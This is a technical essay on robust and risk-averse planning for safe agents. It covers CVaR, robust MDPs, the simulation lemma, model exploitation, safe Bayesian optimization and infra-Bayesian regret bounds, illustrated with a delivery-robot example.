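**The worst-case rule** has a justification in economics that does not depend on safety. Many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one with an unknown bias, whether they must bet on heads or tails. No single probability can justify both preferences, because heads and tails would each have to be less likely than one half. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave axioms that permit such preferences, and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as if choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected value over a set of probability distributions, a rule called maxmin expected utility. The theorem doesn't determine which distributions belong in the set, so it supports the form of the robust value but not any particular margin.

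Bayesians object that the rule ignores how plausible each model is. The tunnel would still be worth 0 if the probability of a blockage were one in a million, as long as the set included a model in which the tunnel is blocked. They also object that the beliefs the rule implies depend on what is at stake. A worst-case robot values the tunnel as if it were sure that the tunnel is blocked, but it would value a bet that pays out on a blockage as if it were sure that the tunnel is clear.

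The worst-case rule can also prevent learning. Suppose the robot has 100 parcels to deliver, and a stranded robot loses its parcel but is otherwise unharmed. It could send the first parcel through the tunnel and use the long route for the rest if that fails. This plan earns 99.6 per parcel on average, and its CVaR is 95.5, so the average and CVaR rules both favor it. In the worst model, though, it earns 91.1, against 92 for the long route alone. The worst-case robot therefore never tries the tunnel, even though trying it would risk only one parcel. Gaskett (2003), as cited by Cohen and Hutter (2020) in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, found in experiments that a learning agent did more harm than good by maximizing its worst-case return.

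A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that the robust value is the performance the operator can promise without relying on anyone's prior, rather than a belief. A certificate may require exactly that. This argument seems right when a failure is unacceptable and the probabilities are guesses, but it is a poor reason to refuse a test that needs few resources.

### Risk aversion as a limited adversary

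CVaR and the worst-case rule look like answers to different problems, one about chance and the other about ignorance. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that CVaR is itself a worst case. An adversary may multiply each transition probability at step $t$ by a factor $\delta_t$, as long as the probabilities still sum to one and the product of the factors along any path stays within a budget $\eta$. For a total cost $C$,

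$$\text{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(C) = \max_{\delta_1 \cdots \delta_T \,\le\, \eta} \mathbb{E}_\delta[C],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ is the expectation under the altered probabilities. For costs, CVaR averages the highest outcomes instead of the lowest.

At the 10% level, the budget is 10, so the adversary can raise the long route's failure probability from 8% to 80%. The robot's expected earnings are then 20, as in the table.

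The budget covers the whole path, so the adversary cannot do its worst at every step. Suppose a route has ten legs, each with a 10% chance of a delay. In the worst 10% of trips, the robot averages about 2.8 delays. If the planner instead applied CVaR to each leg separately, the adversary would get a fresh budget on each one and could make all ten delays certain, though their true probability is one in ten billion. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami with showing that this step-by-step version is equivalent to a robust MDP with a rectangular set, and they call it very conservative.

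Planning against the step-by-step adversary is not always more conservative than planning against one with a single budget for the whole trip. If each of ten legs has a 1% chance of ending the trip, the step-by-step adversary can raise the overall failure probability from 10% to 65%, while the whole-trip adversary can raise it to 96%.

The equivalence extends beyond CVaR to every coherent risk measure. A coherent risk measure meets four conditions. One is that an option whose reward is never lower than another's must have at least as high a value, and another is that doubling all rewards doubles the value. Grand-Clément explains in his lecture notes that every such measure is the worst-case expected value over some convex set of distributions, so choosing a coherent risk measure means choosing a set. Entropic value at risk, for example, limits how far the adversary can move the distribution,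 as measured by relative entropy. At the 10% level, this adversary can make the long route fail almost 97% of the time, which reduces the route's value to about 3.

The same formula can thus express aversion to either kind of uncertainty, depending on where the set comes from. An interval for a transition probability shrinks as data accumulate, but the budget in CVaR is a constant that reflects the operator's attitude to risk. After another 200,000 trips, the long route's robust value would be close to its true success rate, but its CVaR would still be about 20.

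The two kinds of set also treat unseen hazards differently. The CVaR adversary can only multiply probabilities, so it can't make an event possible if the nominal model gives it a probability of zero. If the robot has never slipped on a ramp and its model leaves slipping out, CVaR adds no protection against slipping at any level of caution. An interval for the probability of slipping does add protection if its upper bound is above zero.

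### An error in the standard algorithm

Chow and colleagues also proposed a form of value iteration for finding the policy with the best CVaR. It treats the remaining risk level as part of the state, so the agent can be more cautious after some events than after others. According to *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), many later methods built on this procedure until Hau and colleagues found MDPs in which it does not find the optimal policy.

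Their counterexample needs only one decision. The adversary divides its budget among the states, and the algorithm lets the agent choose the best action for each division. A real agent has to fix its policy without knowing how the budget will be divided. The computed value can therefore be higher than any policy achieves, however finely the algorithm divides the risk levels, and overestimating the value is the dangerous error for a safety margin.

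The equivalence between CVaR and the limited adversary still holds, because it concerns a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues prove that the recursive calculation correctly evaluates such a policy, so an engineer can still use it to check a policy found by another method. Algorithms that track the reward earned so far, instead of the risk level, are also unaffected, but they are harder to run because that reward can take a wide range of values.

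### One measure for both kinds

If the same formula works for chance and for ignorance, an agent might not need to separate them. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) tested this idea on agents that learn from a fixed set of data. These agents tend to exploit errors in their model, choosing actions that look good only because the data do not cover them. Most methods add a penalty to discourage this and handle chance separately, if at all.

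The 1R2R algorithm trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state. In each imagined step, it draws several possible next states from the ensemble, uses a risk measure such as CVaR to shift probability towards those with the lowest value, and continues from a state drawn from the shifted distribution. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on these pessimistic sequences and the real data. The possible next states are spread out when the environment is noisy or the networks' predictions differ, so the policy learns to avoid both situations.

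Rigter and colleagues derive the size of the penalty for a simple case. Suppose that both the noise and the networks' predictions follow normal distributions, with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_E$, and that value changes by $K$ per unit of the next state. At the 10% level, CVaR then lowers the value by

$$1.755\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

Because the safety margin depends on the square root of the total variance, the networks' disagreement adds less to it when the environment is noisier. In the earlier braking example, the three networks' predictions had a variance of 0.027. Without any noise, this disagreement would add 29 cm to the robot's planned braking distance. With a noise variance of 0.04 it adds 10 cm, and with 0.4 only 4 cm. Noise therefore makes the agent less cautious about its own ignorance, even though any bias the networks have on an unfamiliar floor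 is no smaller.

Some of the tests used simulated robots without randomness, where ignorance was the only thing to avoid. 1R2R outperformed most of the other methods on these tests, and training broke down on several data sets without its risk aversion. Two other tasks had randomness. In one, the agent had to exchange one currency for another before a deadline, and in the other, it had to choose doses of two HIV drugs. The table gives normalized scores, averaged over five training runs.

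| Version of 1R2R | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| With a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |

In the currency task, risk aversion doubled the score on the worst 10% of runs and reduced the average score by a fifth. Replacing the ensemble with a single network made little difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from aversion to chance. The HIV results are similar, but scores without risk aversion varied so much between training runs that the comparison is weak.

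The results were poorer for simulated robots disturbed by random forces. Rigter and colleagues report that 1R2R scored best on most of these data sets, but not on those that mix records from a mediocre and an expert controller. On one of the mixed data sets, 1R2R scored 10.8 on the worst 10% of runs, against 60.2 for a simple method with no risk aversion. They also tuned the settings of 1R2R and most of its competitors by testing policies in the real task, which an agent limited to old data for safety reasons could not do.

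Rigter and colleagues apply their measure at each step, so the error that Hau and colleagues found does not affect it, but using a fresh budget at every step makes the method more cautious. They suggest that future versions adjust the aversion to each kind of uncertainty separately, which might matter if the estimates of either are poorly calibrated. The evidence on ensembles in the previous section suggests that poor calibration is normal.

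Agents that learn by acting have a stronger reason to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because they should avoid actions with random outcomes but try actions they know little about. In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo et al., 2024), the agent can subtract a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty from each action's estimated value. It then adds a random amount whose spread grows with the epistemic uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest total. As a result, it sometimes chooses unfamiliar actions but rarely chooses familiar ones with unpredictable outcomes. On a set of miniature Atari games, it learned faster than agents using similar methods.

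Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, object to methods that explore according to a weighted sum of the two uncertainties. Since aleatoric uncertainty never goes away, such an agent keeps returning to risky situations. In their method, the agent's uncertainty about the model shapes a single distribution of returns, and the agent subtracts the variance of that distribution from the expected return. It beat three alternatives on two Atari games and a driving simulator. An agent that explored by epistemic uncertainty alone did badly at driving, where the rewards punished unsafe behavior. None of these tests measured how the rules perform when the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is wrong and a single mistake could do serious harm.

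### Pessimism with a mentor

A cautious agent that never explores may never improve. Cohen and Hutter address this by having someone else explore. Their agent starts with a prior over a possibly infinite list of world-models and updates it from observations. At each step it selects models in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, then plans for the worst model among them. Because this worst-case rule selects models by plausibility, it avoids part of the Bayesian objection. With $\beta = 0.90$, the robot would consider only the model in which the tunnel is clear, and would drive in. With $\beta = 0.97$, it would also consider the model in which the tunnel is blocked, and would take the long route.

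The agent can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human operator. To decide when, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior at random from its current beliefs, and computes how well the mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

Suppose the robot with $\beta = 0.97$ expects its mentor to use the tunnel, and that we treat each trip separately. The mentor's value is 1 if the drawn world has a clear tunnel, compared with 0.92 for the robot's own plan. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the robot hands control to the mentor on about 4% of trips. The first time the mentor drives into the tunnel, the robot learns whether it is clear.

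Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their main safety result is that, for any unprecedented event in a chosen class, the designer can set $\beta$ high enough to make the probability that the agent ever causes its first occurrence as small as desired. The designer does not have to list the events. This is an advantage over a robust MDP, where someone must decide beforehand which states count as failures.

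But the mentor may still cause the event while exploring on the agent's behalf. The event then has a precedent, and the guarantee no longer covers it. This hardly matters in the tunnel, because losing a parcel does little harm whether the remote operator or the robot loses it. If an accident must never happen, safety depends entirely on the mentor's judgment. The ideal agent is also impossible to compute in general, so any real version would need approximations that the proofs don't cover.

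### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter that checks an agent's actions instead of choosing them. Before each action, the filter estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm and rejects the action if the bound is too high. The paper motivates this with the example of a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the members vote, those with wrong theories can outvote the one who correctly predicts harm. A committee that always follows its most worried member is safe but may reject almost everything.

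For each theory $\tau$, the filter multiplies $h_\tau$, the probability of harm according to $\tau$, by $P(\tau \mid D)$, the probability of $\tau$ given the data $D$. It then finds the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's $h_\tau$ as the bound. The table gives an example.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
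| B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

Theory B has the largest product, so the bound is 0.30. Averaging would give 0.05 and the worst case 0.90.

The proof relies on the true theory eventually becoming, and remaining, the most probable one when the data are independent draws from it. From then on, the chosen theory is no more probable than the true one, but the product of its probability and its predicted harm is at least as large as the true theory's, so it must predict at least as much harm.

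The theorem guarantees only that the bound holds eventually. If C is the true theory in the table, the actual probability of harm is three times the bound, and the theorem doesn't specify how much data it takes to correct this. That amount depends on how much the theories' predictions differ for the data the agent collects. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for dependent data, which an acting agent usually collects. These bounds hold only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally loosens them.

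The theorem also requires that no two theories predict the same distribution of data, a condition that can fail at the loading ramp. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.90 and predicts a 20% chance of tipping over on the ramp, while another has a probability of 0.10 and predicts that the robot always tips over there. They agree about every other place. The products are 0.18 and 0.10, so the first theory sets the bound, at 0.20. As long as the robot stays off the ramp, no observation can change the odds between the two theories, and if the second is true, the bound stays too low. This is the mechanism-reducible ignorance that Young described, and here the committee's highest risk estimate would be the better guide.

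Both proposals also assume that the true theory is on the agent's list and has a prior probability above zero. Cohen and Hutter argue that the assumption is harmless for a list that includes every computable world-model. No machine can work through that list, so an engineer has to choose a shorter one and may leave out the true theory.

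## Whether a worst-case policy keeps its guarantee in the real environment

The guarantee also requires the real environment to be in the uncertainty set, because robust planning takes the worst case only over models in that set. If the real environment is outside the set, the robust value is a worst case over incorrect models, and the policy's actual return can fall below it.

If it is in the set, the proof that the guarantee carries over takes two lines. Let $P^\star$ be the true model, and suppose the data lead to a set $\mathcal{U}$ that contains $P^\star$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it does, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

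$$V^{\pi}_{P^\star} \;\ge\; \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} V^{\pi}_{P},$$

because the minimum over a set can't exceed the value for any one of its members. The real value is therefore at least the robust value, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Schnitzer and colleagues prove this transfer guarantee for their learned parameter regions. It covers every policy at once, because the choice of policy doesn't affect whether the set contains the true model. A planner can compare millions of policies on the same data and choose the best one without weakening the guarantee. The confidence level applies to the procedure rather than to any particular set. At 95%, up to one data set in twenty may produce a set that excludes the true model, and the engineer can't tell from the set whether this has happened.

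### Assumptions behind the coverage

The figure of $1-\delta$ comes from statistical theorems that make assumptions about the environment and the data. Each of these assumptions can fail in an ordinary building.

The theorems assume that the observed state contains everything relevant to what happens next, as the definition of an MDP requires. Suppose the delivery robot's gripper picked up 80% of the parcels in 2,000 records, with one attempt per parcel. The model has a single state for "parcel on the shelf", so it predicts that the robot will pick up a parcel within three attempts with probability $1-0.2^3 = 0.992$. Using the lower end of a 95% Hoeffding interval for the pickup rate reduces this only to 0.988. But all the failures involved glossy parcels that the gripper can never hold, so the true probability is 0.80 however often the robot tries. More records of the same kind would only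 move the guarantee closer to 0.992.

The guarantee also requires the probabilities to stay the same. Suppose somebody waxes the floor of the long route, and its success rate falls from 0.92 to 0.84, below the required 0.85. If the robot adds new trips to its 2,000 old ones, the combined success rate falls slowly. After 500 more trips it is still 0.90. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound falls below 0.85 only after about 6,700 more trips and over a thousand stranded parcels.

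The intervals assume that trips are independent, which may be false even in an unchanging environment. Suppose the robot made its 2,000 trips over 20 days, 100 per day, on the floor that is wet one day in ten, and that it succeeds on 38% of trips on wet days and 98% on dry days. Its long-run success rate is 0.92. But there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 days is wet and a 27% chance that only one is, and in both cases the lower bound is above 0.92. The lower bound should exceed the true rate at most 1.25% of the time, but here it does so 39% of the time. This happens because trips on the same day share the same floor condition, so the sample is closer to 20 independent observations than to 2,000.

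An interval for a fixed number of trials also loses its coverage if the engineer recalculates it after every trip and stops as soon as the lower bound is high enough. If the true rate were exactly 0.85, the lower bound would eventually rise above 0.85, however strict the confidence level.

The engineer must also know which outcomes are possible, as Suilen and colleagues explicitly assume, because only listed outcomes have intervals. Suppose the robot rides an elevator whose only listed outcomes are the ground floor and the first floor, but the elevator gets stuck between them on one ride in 1,000. The robot would have about a 14% chance of completing 2,000 rides without getting stuck, and no model in its uncertainty set would include getting stuck as an outcome.

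A real accident shows how serious such an omission can be. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, cite a robotaxi that had no model of a pedestrian trapped under its chassis and kept driving, dragging the person along. They present this as an agent exploiting its model's errors. It seems a better example of a missing state than of exploitation, because nothing in their description suggests that the planner gained from the error.

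Finally, any structure the engineer builds into the model has to be right. Parameter tying, for instance, pools the trials from several legs of a route. Suppose nine legs have a survival rate of 0.995 and the tenth has a rate of 0.95. With equal numbers of trials on each, the pooled rate is 0.9905. For a trip over all ten legs, the pooled and true rates both give a success probability of about 0.91, so the mistake hardly matters. But if a new job takes the robot over the tenth leg ten times, the model still predicts 0.91, while the true probability is 0.60.

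### How much a breach can cost

When one of these assumptions fails, the true model may be only slightly outside the set. The loss then depends on how much errors in single transitions can change the value of a whole plan.

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for a factor $\gamma$ less than the one before, so that no policy can have a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$. For a fixed policy, let $v$ be the vector of values under the true transition matrix $P$, and $\hat v$ the vector under the model $\hat P$. In each row, the absolute differences between $P$ and $\hat P$ add up to at most $\varepsilon$. Subtracting the two value equations gives

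$$v - \hat v = \gamma \hat P (v - \hat v) + \gamma (P - \hat P)\, v.$$

Let $D$ be the largest difference between $v$ and $\hat v$ at any state. The first term is then at most $\gamma D$. In the second, each row of $P - \hat P$ adds up to zero, so we can subtract the same number from every entry of $v$ without changing the result. Subtracting the midpoint of the possible range leaves entries no larger than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ in size. Therefore

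$$D \le \gamma D + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This result is the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 49.5, when the maximum value is 100. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 means the model misplaces only half a percentage point of probability at each step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps here.

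Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this bound is loose, especially when $\varepsilon$ is greater than $1-\gamma$. The derivation lets the model misplace another $\varepsilon/2$ of the total probability at every step, as if none of it were already misplaced. After enough steps it has counted more misplaced probability than there is. Lobel and Parr instead follow the probability that the true process and the model still have in common. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of it survives each step, so at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ is left after $t$ steps. When the rewards are known, this gives

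$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}.$$

| Transition error $\varepsilon$ | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$. In its last row, the simulation lemma allows an error of 495 in a value that can't exceed 100. Lobel and Parr's bound can't be improved, because a pair of models reaches it. In one, a machine earns 1 at every step forever, for a value of 100. In the other, it has a 0.5% chance per step of moving to a state that it never leaves and where it earns nothing, which lowers the value to 66.9.

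Most model errors do less damage than this, because the example requires a harmful error at every step, none of which can be undone. But getting stranded is that kind of error, so the worst case is plausible for a robot.

The same argument shows how much model error a safety margin can cover. If the true model is within $\varepsilon$ of some model in the uncertainty set, the real probability of success over $H$ steps is at least the robust value minus $1-(1-\varepsilon/2)^H$. A margin of 0.05 therefore covers errors of up to half a percentage point per leg on a ten-leg route, but only a twentieth of a percentage point per leg on a 100-leg route.

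Lobel and Parr explain that a planner that optimizes in the wrong model can lose up to twice the bound on the error in a single policy's value. The model may overestimate the value of the policy the planner chooses and underestimate the value of the one it should have chosen, each by up to the bound.

### How planning finds the model's errors

The simulation lemma needs a bound on the model's error at every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. The *Survey* describes a second version that measures the error only on the data but adds a term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Planning usually increases that difference because it searches for a policy better than the old one.

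A nominal planner also tends to overestimate the value of the action it chooses. An action can have the highest predicted value because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and the planner can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose the robot has 20 routes, each with a true success rate of 0.80, and has tried each one 20 times. The estimates are right on average, but the best record among them will show about 19 successes on average. The planner will therefore predict about 95% success for a route that succeeds 80% of the time. The gap would grow with more routes.

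Lower bounds that hold for all 20 routes at once remove this bias. At 95% confidence, a route with 19 successes gets a lower bound of about 0.66, which is below its true rate of 0.80 even though the planner picked it because of lucky results. This is why a guarantee that covers every policy is useful in practice. But the bound is well below the true rate, so a requirement of 0.75 would rule out this route even though the route meets it.

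The errors in a learned world model can be much larger than sampling noise. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of a maze agent whose model lets it pass through walls. If the model is wrong about one wall, a random walk may never reach that wall, but a planner looking for the shortest path will go straight through it. Researchers call this model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that $\pi$ is strictly better in reality and $\pi'$ is strictly better in the model. The paper proves that on the set of all policies that may change over time, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same holds for a set of policies that depend only on the state, provided the set contains a small region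 of policies that vary continuously. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. By contrast, in reward hacking, where an agent exploits errors in its reward function, there is always some imperfect reward function that never reverses a ranking on a finite list of policies, apart from degenerate cases.

A single reversed pair of policies makes a model exploitable, even if the two differ by a tiny amount or are so poor that no planner would choose either, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. The paper therefore also defines a version with a tolerance, and uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a horizon within which a planner is safe from exploitation beyond that tolerance. I calculate from the same bound that, with a transition error of 0.01, the error in a policy's value stays below 5% of the maximum only if $\gamma$ is at most 0.913, an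 effective horizon of about 11 steps.

Short horizons seem to help in practice too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tests an agent that uses model predictive control with a learned model to swing a two-link pendulum upright. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the model's predicted returns were close to the actual ones. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and constant replanning. Planning in a learned model therefore doesn't always lead to serious exploitation, but this result comes from one simulated task, and the paper acknowledges that models of other environments may be less accurate.

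### What pessimism can correct

Replanning can only correct errors that the agent survives. An agent that has only a fixed data set, or can't risk even one mistake, has to avoid errors in advance. The usual method is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain.

The derivation of the simulation lemma shows how large the penalty has to be. Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$, and suppose the planner reduces the reward for that action by

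$$u(s,a) = \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon(s,a)}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

This is the most the error can add to the predicted value in one step. If the penalty cancels it at every step, the penalized value of any policy is at most its real value, however extensively the planner searches.

This guarantee has two weaknesses. First, the penalty can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, it is 0.495 per step, almost half the maximum reward per step. Second, $\varepsilon(s,a)$ is unknown, so practical methods replace it with an estimate such as ensemble disagreement. If all the networks share a bias, the penalty can be close to zero even where the error is large, and penalizing the other errors will steer the planner toward the unpenalized ones.

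Other methods build the pessimism into the model. RAMBO, by Rigter and colleagues, trains the model adversarially to lower the policy's value. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) proposes a successor, ROMI, which trains its model to predict next states whose value is close to the lowest within an uncertainty set. The designer can adjust the size of the set, which makes the degree of caution easier to control. But the transfer guarantee applies only if the designer chooses a set large enough to contain the real environment's dynamics.

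Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* that existing methods are often too pessimistic because they give up generalization for robustness, even though some unfamiliar regions follow the same physics as familiar ones. Their method keeps a probability distribution over models and alternates between updating it and updating the policy. They prove that this procedure converges, but convergence doesn't make the resulting policy safe, since, as they also say, limited data can't single out one model, and a distribution over models can give the wrong one high probability.

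Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to repair the model instead of avoiding its weak points. Their method, RENEW, shows a person two imagined sequences and asks which is physically more realistic, then adjusts the model to make the preferred sequence more likely. The question has to be about realism because someone asked which sequence solves a maze better might choose one that goes through a wall, which would reinforce the error. RENEW starts most of its sequences from states where an ensemble's predictions disagree, so that people give feedback where the model is probably wrong.

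In tests on 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, or to 93.2% when the starting states were chosen at random. A program that knew the true dynamics gave the answers in place of people. Each answer carries little information, and a model learning from scratch needed about a million to match 1,000 recorded transitions.

The tests measured prediction errors and ensemble disagreement, but not whether a planner could still exploit errors in the model. A model that predicts 97% of transitions correctly may still have a gap in one wall that is solid in the real environment, and a planner can exploit that single error.

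### Error bounds with an unknown constant

A better estimate of $\varepsilon(s,a)$ would solve much of this problem. Gaussian processes are the best-known way to get one for continuous systems. A Gaussian process fits a function to data and gives, for each input $x$, a mean prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that grows with distance from the data. Under certain conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function $f$ satisfies

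$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad\text{for all } x.$$

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examine where $\beta$ comes from. They study algorithms that tune a machine by trying different settings, and that must never try an unsafe one. SafeOpt, the best known of these, tries only settings whose lower bound is above a safety threshold. A valid formula for its multiplier is

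$$\beta = \|f\|_k + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\big(I + K/\lambda\big) - 2\ln\delta}.$$

Here $R$ measures the strength of the noise, $K$ contains the similarities between the inputs tried so far, as given by a function $k$ called the kernel, and $\lambda$ is the assumed noise variance. The engineer can compute or estimate all of these. The remaining term, $\|f\|_k$, is the norm of the true function, which the engineer doesn't know. This norm measures roughly how sharply the function bends relative to what is typical under the kernel.

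Data can't supply an upper limit for this norm. Suppose an engineer has measured the robot's braking distance at speeds a tenth of a meter per second apart, and the results lie on a smooth curve. The true curve may still have a narrow peak between two measured speeds, perhaps because the wheels start to vibrate there. A narrower and higher peak makes the norm larger, but the measurements would be the same with or without it. Fiedler and colleagues review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper limit.

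Engineers have therefore usually set $\beta$ to a fixed value such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences in 10,000 runs on each of 100 artificial functions whose norm was exactly 10.

| Version of the algorithm | Runs that never got started | Runs with a safety violation, average | Runs with a safety violation, worst function | Final performance |
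|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta$ fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The allowed error was 1%. With the norm set too low, the algorithm broke the safety limit in 0.9% of runs on average, but in more than one run in eight on the worst function. An engineer with only one machine can't rely on the average. Setting the norm too high is safe but often leaves the algorithm unable to try anything new. Even with the correct norm, the algorithm never got started in almost a third of the runs.

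LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, doesn't use the Gaussian process for safety at all. It needs a limit $L$ on how steeply the function can change and a limit $E$ on the measurement noise. If a setting gave the measurement $y$ and the safety threshold is $h$, every setting within a distance $d$ is safe as long as

$$y - E - L\,d \ge h.$$

With a measurement of 1.2, a noise limit of 0.1, a threshold of 0.85 and a maximum slope of 0.5, the algorithm may move up to half a unit from the measured setting. It then uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a mistake in the Gaussian process reduces performance but not safety.

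The maximum slope is also an unknown constant that data can't certify, since the narrow peak in the braking curve would exceed it too. But an engineer can say what it means and may be able to derive it from the physics. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope from the true function and added 10%, so the zeros in LoSBO's row are results for a correct limit. They also warn against estimating the slope by experiment, because those trials would have to be safe too.

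The problem remains open. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats that engineers currently can't derive a norm limit from typical prior knowledge, and concludes that algorithms which depend on one can't ensure safety in practice. *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the norm from data, separately for different regions, so the algorithm can explore more freely where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives statistical guarantees for such an estimate and tests its algorithm on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum. Such a guarantee has to rest on a further assumption about which functions are plausible, because the same measurements fit functions of any norm above some minimum. The guarantees are therefore consistent with the example of the narrow peak.

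### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

All the methods so far need a complete model of the environment, whether in a set, on a list or within a class of functions. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of its surroundings would need an astronomically large number of states, and the world is far more complex than any computation the agent can carry out. They also object to the simulation lemma's approach, in which the guarantee weakens as the model's error grows, because it usually requires the model to be roughly right everywhere, while real approximations tend to work in some regions and fail in others.

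Their alternative is part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory the two have developed for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each action, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis $M$ gives a convex set of distributions, $M(a)$, for each action $a$. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is always in the set. The real distribution can be a different member each time, and can depend on everything that has happened so far.

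Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the behavior of objects fairly well, but they don't capture how people react to it. A hypothesis can give narrow sets of probability distributions for the objects and wide ones for the people. Several hypotheses can be true at once, because one may cover the kitchen and another the stairs.

The gripper example shows how this relaxes the assumptions of the transfer guarantee. If glossy parcels arrive at random, the hypothesis "a first attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.77, and anything may happen on later attempts" is true, even though it doesn't mention the wrapping. Under this hypothesis, the worst-case probability of succeeding within three attempts is 0.77, just below the true value of 0.80. The ordinary model gave 0.988.

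If the agent knew that $M$ was true, it would choose the action with the best worst case:

$$\max_{a}\; \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\text{reward}].$$

This is the rule of the robust MDP, except that the agent starts with many hypotheses and has to learn which are true. Appel and Kosoy measure its success by regret. Over $T$ rounds, the regret for a true hypothesis is $T$ times the worst-case value above, minus the agent's expected total reward in the least favorable environment that fits the hypothesis.

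An agent with low regret for every hypothesis gets, on average, about as much reward as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the robot considers the hypotheses "the long route always succeeds with probability at least 0.90" and "the tunnel always succeeds with probability at least 0.95". Its average success rate approaches at least 0.90 if only the first is true, and at least 0.95 if both are. Appel and Kosoy avoid the stricter standard of the most reward possible in hindsight because, in some robust MDPs, the regret against it grows exponentially with episode length.

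To learn, the agent needs predictions that are accurate and not too optimistic about reward, and a prediction can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7, the environment always gives 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is always within the hypothesis's set, but the reward is always lower than predicted. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's prediction lies outside its set. Another bettor profits whenever the market's prediction of reward is too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. Since no bettor can win more than that total, neither kind of error can continue indefinitely.

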